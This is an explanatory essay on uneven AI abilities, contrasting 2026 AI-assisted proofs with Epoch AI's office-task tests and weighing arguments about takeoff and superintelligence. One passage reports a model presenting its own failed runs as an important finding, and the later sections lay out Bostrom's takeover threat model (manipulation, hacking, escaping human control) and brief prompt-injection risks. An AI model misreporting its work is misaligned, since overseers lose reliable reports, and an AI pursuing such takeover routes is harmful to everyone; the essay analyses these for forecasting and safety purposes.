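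League and Dawson saw a different kind of failure in wargames set in the Napoleonic era. France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The models seem to have been repeating history instead of responding to the state of the game. The best models in the card games handled unfamiliar situations very well, but those games had a rulebook that described everything that could happen and no famous precedent to copy.

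## Famous proofs and ordinary research work: the gap in 2026

In 2026, AI systems settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, a field with strict rules. In the same months, Epoch AI gave leading models some of its staff's ordinary work, and none did it well enough. A language model can attempt both kinds of work, so a large gap in performance between them is more direct evidence against the claim that intelligence implies broad competence than Deep Blue's narrowness was.

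### Open problems that AI settled

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than n. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported.

In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n switches and a list of conditions, each involving at most three switches, and the solver must determine whether any setting satisfies every condition. Trying every setting takes up to 2<sup>n</sup> attempts, so each extra switch doubles the work. The hypothesis was that no method could avoid this kind of exponential growth. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation*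 (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns prime numbers, such as 7 and 13, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number t, about one number in every log t is prime (log here is the natural logarithm), and adding up 1/log t from 0 to x gives an estimate, li(x), of how many primes there are up to x. As MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains, the hypothesis limits how far such an estimate can be from the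 true count. In one precise form, for every x from 2,657 upwards,

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\log x}{8\pi}$$

where π(x) is the true count and the π on the right is the usual 3.14. There are 78,498 primes up to a million. The estimate is 78,628, so the error is 130, well within the limit of about 550. A computer can confirm this for a million or a billion, but nobody can count primes up to every possible x, so the general statement needs a proof.

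### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. The proof has 17 million lines, probably more Lean code than people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step.

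Experts still had to check that the theorem in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. If someone had defined a function wrongly, a flawless proof could establish a different statement. This check requires reading only the final statement and the definitions it depends on, not all 17 million lines. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, endorsed the proof on the same day.

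Alpöge and Claude produced the proof together. MoveTheNeedle.news summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result therefore shows what a model can do with an expert who knows where to look, while the Anthropic refutation in October is better evidence of what a model can do alone.

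### Epoch AI's own work as a test

Epoch AI's test used 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in October. Six models were each given a workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

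Graders checked each model's work against the requirements Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work, and the model's score was the share it met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A manager would have rejected every one of their results or sent it back for changes.

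One task was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to work from, but its chart was so crowded with information that it communicated very little. Epoch AI's designer made a simple one. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was well defined, than at choosing an informative experiment or interpreting its results.

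Epoch AI tested six newer models in November, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached contractor level in analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which suggests that asking a model to review its own drafts would not fix these problems.

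On Epoch AI's office tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's benchmark index. The general factor in benchmark scores evidently allows large differences in office work. But the gap may reflect Epoch AI's particular tasks more than real work in general. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, finance and chip design.

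### How to read a score of 65%

It would be a mistake to conclude that a model with 65% is about two-thirds of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues warn that the models may be meeting the easier requirements. Another reason is that Epoch AI needs the whole task done properly. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of an acceptable result is

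$$P(\text{all 20}) = p^{20}$$

With p at 65%, the model would succeed about once in 5,500 attempts. At 82% it would succeed once in 53, and at 97% more than half the time. Real requirements aren't independent, so these figures are only an illustration. But they show how a model could improve a great deal while still failing almost every task, then begin to pass many after a fairly small further improvement.

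The finding that no model passed any task also partly reflects how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. A test that drops each task once a model can do it will always show models failing. The failures are real, but a fair measure of progress would also count the removed tasks.

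### Many attempts and one attempt

The public hears about the problems that AI solves and rarely about the ones it fails, whereas Epoch AI counted every attempt. Suppose a model had only a 1% chance of solving any given open problem and a laboratory tried it on 300 of them. The chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 95%. Lean would identify the successes, and the laboratory could discard the rest. But a 1% chance of writing an excellent research report is almost worthless, because an expert would have to read about a hundred reports to find an excellent one.

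The ability to retry therefore explains some of the contrast, but luck can't explain all of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 98% across the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The same model averaged 65% on Epoch AI's 11 tasks. Epoch AI's employees regularly do tasks like these, but almost none of them could solve the FrontierMath problems.

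### Why mathematics moved first

Automatic checking also helps during training, since it provides the verifiable reward that reinforcement learning needs. A developer can produce almost unlimited practice problems by changing the conditions of old ones, and a program can check the new answers. AlphaZero had the same advantage when it played against itself. By contrast, an organisation like Epoch AI has a limited number of past reports, and an expert would have to grade each new practice report by hand.

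Mathematical problems are also unusually self-contained. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state, and anything else a solver needs is in published mathematics. Someone writing a research report has to know what the readers already believe, which result would surprise them and what the organisation published last month.

Missing background doesn't explain GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the output limit, though, because the model had chosen the limit itself and could see that many runs had returned nothing. A possible explanation is that practice problems in mathematics come already posed and guaranteed to make sense, while a researcher has to keep checking whether the experiment is broken. A model could solve a million set problems without getting much practice at this kind of checking.

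The Riemann proof shows a smaller version of the same gap. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Some proofs may have no short explanation. But we would expect explanations to lag behind proofs even within mathematics, because Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether a reader will understand it.

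Persuasion doesn't fit this account well. It also lacks an automatic check, yet slowed-down models matched champion debaters. One difference may be that the internet is full of arguments, while researchers rarely publish their abandoned drafts or the experiments they recognised as faulty. If so, the skills most likely to lag are those with neither an automatic check nor a large written record.

### Toner's reasons to expect lasting unevenness

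Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, gave a more general account before these results in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. She disputes the common view that AI's unevenness is temporary. She accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, and that it could be very disruptive soon, but argues that different abilities may arrive at very different times and that the order matters.

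She starts with the difficulty of checking results. For instance, it may take years to learn whether a business strategy worked. Her more everyday example is planning the summer for several children, with camps of different lengths, uneven reviews and friends who are going to some camps but not others. This doesn't take great intelligence, but it would be hard to define a reward for it.

Another obstacle is context that nobody has written down. A programmer can paste a whole code base into a model, but one of Toner's colleagues manages research grants through several awkward university websites, with guidance documents that are sometimes out of date. The job depends on knowing whom to ask for an exception, and whether to email or call them. A developer could perhaps build a system for this university, but would have to redo much of the work for the next one.

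Toner also expects AI to lag where someone is trying to make it fail. Unlike a scientist's own assistant, a military system faces an enemy with every reason to deceive it. Attackers can hide instructions in the text that a model reads, so an AI negotiator that reads an enemy general's messages would be exposed to this kind of attack. None of the 2026 proofs tests whether AI can withstand such deception, because proving a theorem involves no opponent trying to mislead the solver.

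Her last reason is physical work, which she sees even in jobs that look purely mental, such as event planning, where it helps to walk through the venue. Her husband, a chemist, builds parts for his experiments and replaces them when they don't quite work. In principle, an experienced colleague could advise him over a video call, but would be drawing on decades of handling equipment. Toner doubts that a system without such experience would do well.

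The Epoch AI results fit her first two reasons fairly well. The other two can't explain them, since the tasks were all on a computer and nobody was trying to trick the models. Some unevenness would therefore probably remain even in fully digital work with no adversaries.

### How quickly a gap can close

The obvious reply is that critics have often pointed to a weakness shortly before it disappeared. A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, in which players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of the games and leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the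 standard setup.

The 30-point difference between the two setups shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model. According to MindStudio, a software company, the adapter behind an earlier near-perfect score by GPT-6 Astra kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next, as OpenAI's own products normally do. A model that loses its reasoning between steps may have to work out the same things about the game again. Some apparent gaps in ability may be just as easy to fix.

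ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that gaps can close within months, but weaker evidence that they will close on tasks where results are hard to check. A program can check whether a player has won, so the games suit reinforcement learning, and developers had eight months to train models on similar games. According to MindStudio, the ARC Prize team cautioned that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence.

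Rapid progress at work that needs judgement would be a better reply to Toner, and there is some sign of it. Anthropic's best score on Epoch AI's tasks rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%, though the two rounds may not be comparable. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He still finds important areas where it is much worse than people, but says the gaps are no longer simple errors and have become harder to describe.

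### Task length in different domains

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a way to compare such gaps across domains. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes the method. People and AI systems attempt the same tasks, 170 of them in the original study, and the researchers record how long successful people take. They then fit a curve that can be written as

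$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped curve from Epoch AI's index. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With β = 1, a model with a 100-minute horizon would succeed at 73% of 50-minute tasks and 27% of 200-minute tasks.

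METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon measure to other benchmarks. In July 2025, the horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were up to about a hundred times shorter. METR warned that the result for any single benchmark was noisy.

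These figures allow both sides of the argument to be partly right. Suppose one skill has a horizon a hundred times shorter than another, and both double every four months. The weaker skill will reach any given horizon later by

$$\log_2(100) \times 4 \approx 27 \text{ months}$$

The ratio stays at a hundred, so the profile remains just as uneven, but each particular weakness disappears in a little over two years. With a doubling time of seven months, this would take almost four years.

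Models have become better at using a screen since then. Slay the Spire is a strategy card game in which a model has to click the right things and plan over a long session. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best model wins 20% of runs, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

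METR's updates have not changed the general picture. METR (2026) re-estimated its software horizons in January with a new set of tasks and still found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. It adds that a model with an eight-hour horizon could not do a professional's day of work, because the human times are closer to those of a new employee or outside contractor, who lacks the background that experienced staff have built up. Similarly, in the only Epoch AI task where models came close, the two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor but not as well as an employee.

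## The argument that a superintelligent system would acquire every skill

An AI that proves famous theorems but fails at ordinary office work is good evidence that skills don't develop together. It is much weaker evidence that the gaps will last, because a system that was good enough at AI research might build the skills it lacked. It could acquire them this way even if skills neither transferred between domains nor correlated with one another. For example, a theorem-prover that was initially bad at dealing with people could eventually become better at it than any diplomat.

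### From one skill to the rest

The best-known version of this argument is in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom accepts that AI systems might have very different skill profiles, but thinks a system could use a few narrow skills to gain many others. For example, an AI with strong research skills might use them to develop social skills.

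Bostrom names six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. Intelligence amplification would let the AI improve itself. Strategizing would help it reach distant goals against opposition, and social manipulation would help it win support and escape human control. It could steal computers and money by hacking, develop weapons through technology research, and fund its other activities through economic productivity.

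Intelligence amplification is the natural starting point for acquiring every skill, but perhaps not the only one. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion pointed out that an AI with extraordinary social skills could get human researchers to improve it, and one with a lot of money could pay them to do so.

One way to set out the argument is:

1. Some AI system will become far better than people at designing and training AI.
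2. A good enough designer could give a machine any mental skill that people have.
3. The system could get the data, practice and feedback that each missing skill requires.
4. The system, or the people running it, would want it to have those skills.
5. In the skills that matter, there is a lot of room above the best human.

Therefore, the system would become far better than people at nearly every skill that matters.

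The second premise is hard to deny, because human brains already have these skills and nobody has found a reason why only a brain could have them. The fourth is plausible too. *General intelligence*, an article on the forum LessWrong, illustrates it by comparing AlphaGo, which could only choose moves on the board, with a more general system that has the same goal. The general system might learn that its opponent is human, that people play worse when tired, and that a phone call at night wakes them. It would then have a reason to learn about people, even though its designers only wanted it to win at Go.

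The first premise is less secure than the famous proofs make it seem. AI research involves a lot of coding, which a computer can check, but it also involves choosing informative experiments, and Epoch AI found leading models weak at this. Even if the first premise is true, the conclusion depends on the third and fifth.

### One brain, many trades

Yudkowsky's main evidence that abilities share a common source is human evolution, and *General intelligence* sets out the case in detail. Bees build hives by instinct and beavers build dams, while a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet people learned to farm, build rockets and run governments. Evolution can't have prepared people for each of these separately, since their ancestors never did any of them.

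The article argues that very different trades must share a lot of mental work. A ship's captain and a smith, for example, both have to break a long job into stages and correct their movements as they go, though an ancient Greek would have thought they had little in common. A brain that improved at these things would improve at both trades. We probably underestimate how similar most skills are, because we notice the differences between ships and anvils more easily than the shared work.

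The real dispute is over how closely skills are related. Someone who can drive a blue car needs no lessons to drive a red one, but a program can play perfect tic-tac-toe and be unable to recognise a cat. The evolutionary case makes it likely that the relation between proving theorems and persuading people lies somewhere between these extremes, though it doesn't show where.

The argument also has two weaknesses. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, points out that a much larger growth in brain size before humans appeared brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's advantage over us to a man's over a mouse, and Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant's.

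The other weakness is that it took millions of people, passing on what they had learned over thousands of years, to master farming, rockets and politics. Someone born 20,000 years ago with much the same brain could do none of the three. Culture may therefore explain much of the success that the argument attributes to intelligence. This objection is weaker for a language model, though, because pre-training gives it a large part of that culture at the start.

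### Hanson's many tools

Hanson thinks the word "intelligence" misleads people into imagining a single thing that a machine could increase. In 2011 he parodied the idea with a theory of "betterness". Someone discovers its basics, uses them to become healthier, richer and better at improving the theory, and soon rules the world. Hanson says we don't worry about this because things can be good in too many ways for one theory to improve them all. He argues that an intelligent thing is likewise just one with many useful abilities, and that there is generally no quick way to improve them all together.

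The parody isn't quite fair, since better tea and better cars have almost nothing in common, whereas many mental tasks require memory and planning. But Hanson had also used a historical case in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, held in blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is slang for an AI suddenly improving itself.) Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries, and asked why Douglas Engelbart had not achieved this.

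In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Six years later his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argued that this was because a useful tool requires thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

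Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project lacked "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. The mouse may have saved Engelbart's engineers some time, but it didn't improve their brains. An AI that improved its own design would do the next round of design with a better mind. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the concept and didn't see why AIs would build on their successes more than human tool teams do.

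Language models have since provided evidence for both sides. Pre-training looks a lot like the single method that Hanson doubted, since one procedure improved performance in law, history and programming together. But Hanson could reply that the internet already contained the thousands of small insights, and that pre-training only collected them. This would explain why practice in mathematics helped so little with puzzles that seem to be rare in the training text.

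Even if Hanson is right about how skills work, a system that designs AI much faster than people do could still acquire them by making the thousands of small improvements itself. In *General Evolvable Brains*, Hanson suggests that human brains may be so flexible because they have an unusually large set of mental modules, which can connect in many ways. A machine with enough modules could also be very general, but someone or something would have to build each one.

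### Whether minds fit on one scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject an assumption behind much of this debate, that one can rank minds from less to more intelligent, with mice near the bottom, people above them and superintelligence at the top. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes "savant systems", which greatly exceed people at some things and fall well below them at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because its pattern of strengths is unlike ours, and they doubt that it will ever outperform us at virtually everything.

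Their best example concerns programs that recognise objects in photographs. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the program labels it as something else. Later experiments found that the programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see, which counts against some critics' conclusion that such programs understand nothing. The programs reach many of the same answers as people but in a different way, so they make different mistakes. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

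If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, a machine far above Einstein on the scale wouldn't necessarily be able to talk anyone into anything. But the numbered argument doesn't use the scale, because its first premise is only about skill at AI research. A different architecture helps explain why a system might not gain a skill automatically, but not why a system that can redesign itself couldn't add what it lacks, as Meta's engineers did when they gave Cicero a language model.

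The case against a single scale of intelligence is strongest where abilities are only weakly correlated. Language models' scores on ordinary benchmarks correlate strongly with one another, so the best evidence against a single scale comes from comparing models with people. The same systems can be ahead of people on science questions and behind them on visual puzzles.

### Practice without people

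A system can't learn a skill just by being clever enough to deserve it. It has to find out which of its attempts worked, and for some skills only other people can tell it. Each of Bostrom's superpowers includes some parts that a machine could practise alone and others that it couldn't:

| Superpower | Quick to practise | Slow or scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Training and testing small models | Very large training runs |
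| Strategizing | Games and simulated conflicts | Real wars and crises |
| Social manipulation | Simulated listeners, short chats | Lasting changes of mind, decisions with high stakes |
| Hacking | Attacks on copies of known software | Defences the attacker can't examine |
| Technology research | Calculations and simulated designs | Physical prototypes |
| Economic productivity | Work that a program can check | Customers' reactions |

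Suppose a system needs twenty rounds of trial and revision to get good at something. If each round is a nine-minute conversation, it could finish in three hours. If each round requires waiting six months to see whether people still hold their new opinion, it would need ten years. Running a million copies would allow far more attempts in each round, but each round would still take six months.

The system could avoid the wait if it had an accurate simulation of people. The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues used to pick the best of a chatbot's twelve or more drafts was a simple version. If the drafts' predicted and true effects both follow bell curves, the expected benefit of choosing this way is

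$$\text{gain} = \rho\,\sigma\,m_n$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the predicted effect of a draft and its true effect, and σ is the standard deviation of the true effects. The last term, m<sub>n</sub>, is how far the best of n random draws from a standard bell curve lies above the average. It is about 1.63 for twelve drafts and 3.24 for a thousand.

| Correlation of prediction with truth (ρ) | Drafts | Expected gain |
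|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.49σ |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.97σ |
| 0.6 | 12 | 0.98σ |

Doubling the accuracy of the predictions helps about as much as writing eighty times as many drafts. The extra drafts require only computing power, but better predictions require knowing more about people. A superintelligent system might learn much more than Hackenburg and colleagues did from the same training conversations, and from the vast record of human argument on the internet. At some point it would still need new conversations, which the owner of a popular chatbot could collect quickly.

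So the third premise is fairly plausible for ordinary persuasion, where there are many listeners and feedback is easy to get. It is much less plausible for persuading the general to surrender. Very few generals face that decision in any year, so the system would have to practise on other people and hope that what it learned also worked on him. Where a system can't practise a skill directly, acquiring it still depends on transfer.

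### Skills with a ceiling

The fifth premise is false for any skill that people already perform as well as possible. Two careful players of tic-tac-toe will always draw, so a superintelligence would do no better against a careful ten-year-old than another careful ten-year-old would. Some problems are beyond any mind. *General intelligence* gives the example of a long random string scrambled by a secure code. Whoever scrambled it knows the answer, but no one else could work it out with all the computing power in the universe. Nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time, because the information needed to predict the toss isn't available.

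Other skills have no visible ceiling but become steadily more expensive to improve. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference d between two players:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Ignoring draws, a chess player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of games, and one rated 400 points above should win 91%. Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, notes that the ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms grew exponentially. If each doubling of resources added 50 points, a program would need four times its rival's resources to lead by 100 points and 256 times to lead by 400.

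There is no rating scale for persuasion, so people argue from examples about how persuasive anyone could become. Sceptics point out that famous politicians typically rose to power only once or twice, in one country and at one moment, which suggests that they owed much of their success to luck and circumstances. They add that people resist when they sense manipulation. These are good reasons to expect greater intelligence to improve persuasion less than it improves chess, where the rules never change and the result is always clear.

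However, estimates of such ceilings have often been too low. AI beat the best human persuaders in typed conversation, so those people were evidently below the ceiling. The apparent limit on how persuasive a single message can be also did not hold for conversations.

*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* collects human feats to show how far some skills can go. In the most relevant one, the FBI negotiator Chris Voss persuaded two armed bank robbers over the phone to surrender. If a person can do this without seeing the robbers' faces, a much more capable machine might be able to persuade a general to surrender.

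A commenter on the post objected that when police have surrounded a bank and won't trade escape for hostages, surrender is often the robbers' best option, since violence could get them killed or bring them longer sentences. If so, Voss helped frightened people see where their interests lay. That takes great skill, but it is different from getting someone to act against their interests, and persuasion could well have a limit that allows the first but not the second. A general whose army still has food, ammunition and a way out has much better reasons to refuse than the robbers did.

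A persuader that can choose its listeners doesn't need to be as persuasive. If it wins over only 1% of strangers, it can gain a thousand supporters by approaching 100,000 people. This works for raising money or building a political movement, but it doesn't help much when one particular person has to agree.

### Skill and power

Even if all five premises are true and a machine becomes the best scientist, strategist and conversationalist in the world, it might have little power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) says he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains. Someone then asked him whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had defined power instead, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who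 ever lived.

Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate. Games such as Diplomacy and Go are misleading because their designers isolated strategic reasoning and rewarded it. AI systems are improving through training on valuable tasks like coding, but Patel thinks skill at such tasks is only weakly tied to power, and he points out that physicists don't run the world.

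That observation is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose power and intelligence both follow bell curves and have a correlation of only 0.3. Someone with more power than all but one person in a million is about 4.75 standard deviations above average in power. The best guess for their intelligence is 0.3 × 4.75, or about 1.4 standard deviations above average, which is an IQ of around 121. Many physicists would be more intelligent, even if intelligence helped everyone gain power. One of Patel's readers makes the same point by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

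The stronger reply, made by another reader in a comment on Patel's essay, is that thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI could pursue the same goals together and share what they learn far more easily than people can. This fits Patel's view that intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means.

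Copies of an AI can cooperate with each other, but copying doesn't add a skill that the AI lacks. A thousand copies of a poor negotiator would all tend to misread a general in the same way. The copies would also have to earn authority over people, perhaps by being useful. An army that had relied on an AI's supply plans for years, and found them better than its own, might let the AI issue the orders directly. Skill in science and logistics would then lead to power, because people had good reason to trust the AI.

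People can also take that trust back. In the *Superintelligence 8* discussion, one participant imagined an AI that could only trade shares, but did so well enough to acquire much of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would first close the stock markets or make buyers sign on paper in person. Real social skill might let an AI foresee such a reaction and avoid provoking it, so the AI would have a reason to acquire that skill even if it could get rich without it.

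Money would let a system do without some skills. A commenter on *Intelligence Is Not Magic* suggests that an AI in charge of a company could hire people for whatever it was bad at. It could pay a negotiator like Voss to talk to the general. Better still, if it was as good at logistics as people imagine, it could cut off the general's supplies and block his retreat before negotiations began. He would then be in much the same position as the bank robbers, and an ordinary negotiator might be enough.

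## What uneven ability means for forecasts of takeoff

A company that wants AI to speed up its own research needs a system that can do all or most of AI research, even if that system can't comfort a widower or talk to a general. Forecasters who build explicit models of takeoff therefore have to estimate how closely the skills within AI research are correlated, and how long a system with some of them would take to gain the rest.

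### Where generality enters the models

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) measures takeoff from the point where AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to the point where it can do all of them. Effective compute drives progress between the two points. It is the computing power that goes into training a system, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Leaving out nearly all of the detail, the length of takeoff is

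$$T = \frac{G}{g}$$

where G is the gap in effective compute between the 20% system and the 100% system, in powers of ten, and g is how many powers of ten developers gain each year. If the gap were a factor of 10,000 and effective compute grew tenfold a year, takeoff would last four years. With a gap of only 100, it would last two. In Davidson's model AI also helps with the research along the way, so g rises and takeoff is shorter than this.

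Generality affects the forecast through G, the gap between being able to do the first fifth of the tasks and being able to do all of them. If skills arrived together, a system that could do the first fifth would be close to doing the rest, and G would be small. Uneven ability means a large G and, by this measure, a slow takeoff. But G can be large either because AI could do the first tasks early or because it will be able to do the last ones only late. Someone who learns that AI can settle famous conjectures but fails at office work should raise their estimate of G, but that alone isn't a reason to change their forecast of when AI will be able to do all the tasks.

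The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, starts its takeoff elsewhere. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) runs from full automation of coding to superintelligence, and the group's later updates define two milestones in between:

| Milestone | What it means |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
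| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |
| Superintelligence | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

In the model, AI automates coding first and then "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Computers can check much of coding but little of research taste, so a system with uneven abilities could get stuck between the first row and the second. The step to the third row amounts to the claim that intelligence lets a system acquire broad competence.

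For the first milestone, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a calculation simple enough to do by hand. They define uplift as the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates in August were an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at full automation. The excess over one has to grow from 1 to 19:

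$$\log_2(19) \times 5 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which gives May 2028. The inputs are much less certain than the formula. Surveys of Anthropic's employees implied that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling time of about two months, and that would cut the 21 months to eight. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 would stretch the wait to almost four years.

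### The slowest tenth

Suppose AI does a share f of research work s times faster than people did, and people do the rest k times faster than before because they have more help. Research as a whole then speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1-f}{k} + \dfrac{f}{s}}$$

If AI does 90% of research work 100 times faster and the rest continues at the old speed, research as a whole goes 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 9, times faster. Making the AI infinitely fast would only raise this to 10. If AI does 99% of the work 100 times faster, research goes about 50 times faster, so automating another 9% of the work speeds up research far more than making the AI even faster at the first 90%.

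These figures assume that the researchers freed by AI do nothing else. Suppose nine people spend 90 days writing code and running experiments, and a tenth spends another 10 days deciding what to test and working out what the results mean. If AI cuts the 90 days to 0.9, the project takes 10.9 days instead of 100, a speedup of about 9 times. If the other nine then share the tenth person's work perfectly, its 10 days become one. The project takes 1.9 days, a speedup of about 53 times.

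Which figure applies depends on whether the last tenth of the work can be divided, whether the people AI has freed are good at it, and who was doing it before. Some work can't be divided, since ten people can't each interpret a tenth of a result. And if all ten had been spending nine-tenths of their time on code and one-tenth on judgement, no one else is available to help with the judgement, so the right figure is 9.

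Evidence from Anthropic suggests the bottleneck isn't absolute. In a post, METR researcher Kwa discusses the company's report that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. If everything other than coding were a strict bottleneck, people would soon run out of code worth writing. A commenter calculated that, under that assumption, code output could at most double if the other work had taken half of everyone's time. So either staff found a use for the extra code or much of it has little value. Kwa thinks AI has more than doubled what individual researchers get done, but others at METR disagree. One comment in the discussion describes testing more product ideas than before and finding good ones about as often.

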